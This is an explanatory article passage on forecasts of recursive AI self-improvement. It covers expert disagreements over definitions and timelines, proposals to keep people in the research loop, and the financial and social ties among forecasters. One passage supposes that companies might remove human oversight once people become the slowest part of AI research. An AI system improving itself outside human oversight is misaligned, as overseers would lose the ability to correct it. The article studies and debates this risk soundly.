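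Peter Bentley of University College London told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AI by itself. He pointed out that programs have improved themselves for decades, for example by imitating evolution. He thinks the hard part is for AI to do the research behind a more capable successor without depending on human expertise and physical infrastructure.

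Chan and colleagues would agree that new hardware takes years, but they argue that better software on existing chips could be enough for an explosion. Bentley's point about hardware therefore weakens their case only if software gains run out early. His demand for exhaustive testing in the real world is a stronger objection. A program can check whether training code runs faster, but finding out whether a new model is better at biology or management may require slow experiments outside the computer.

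In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that self-improvement without people is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They would rather have developers train AI to do research with people instead, from forming ideas to running experiments. If they are right that this is easier, progress could speed up a great deal while people stayed in the loop. But a company racing its rivals might still remove people once they became the slowest part of the research.

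Some people outside AI companies also think the full loop is near, but the view is stronger inside them. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. The interviews predate most of the 2026 results, so opinions may have changed.

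### Disagreements about words and about facts

Thickstun also says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Bentley calls the idea nonsense, but the two don't contradict each other, because Thickstun means AI that helps people and Bentley means AI that improves itself alone. Mowshowitz warns of the same confusion about dates, because some forecasters are predicting when AI will take over research and others are predicting when people will no longer be able to change the outcome.

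Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Lifland and Mowshowitz both use AI Futures' definition of a superhuman AI researcher and have read the same METR report. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings after ignoring what the companies had been reporting for months.

People can also agree about future benchmark scores and still expect very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone who expects scores to rise quickly may still expect AI to take longer, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of real ability. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up with longer timelines. Higher scores alone therefore won't settle the dispute. Measurements of real research work, such as those OpenAI has begun to publish, would be more informative.

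### Who benefits from the forecasts

Companies that predict self-improving AI are also raising money and hiring people to build it. Predicting that it will arrive soon can attract investors and staff, and the companies lose little if they are wrong. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Lilian Weng left the company she had co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Elon Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

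Outsiders have sometimes been much less confident than the companies. In late 2025, before the recent acceleration was clear, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

Commercial interest can't fully explain why some forecasters think the loop is near, because AI Futures makes the earliest forecast and wants companies to pause. However, its forecast depends heavily on data from Anthropic, which METR could see only with the company's permission. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it disclosed that one co-author of its report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The field is also small. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has also warned of very rapid progress. None of this shows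 that the forecasts are wrong, but people who share data and often talk to one another can make the same mistake.
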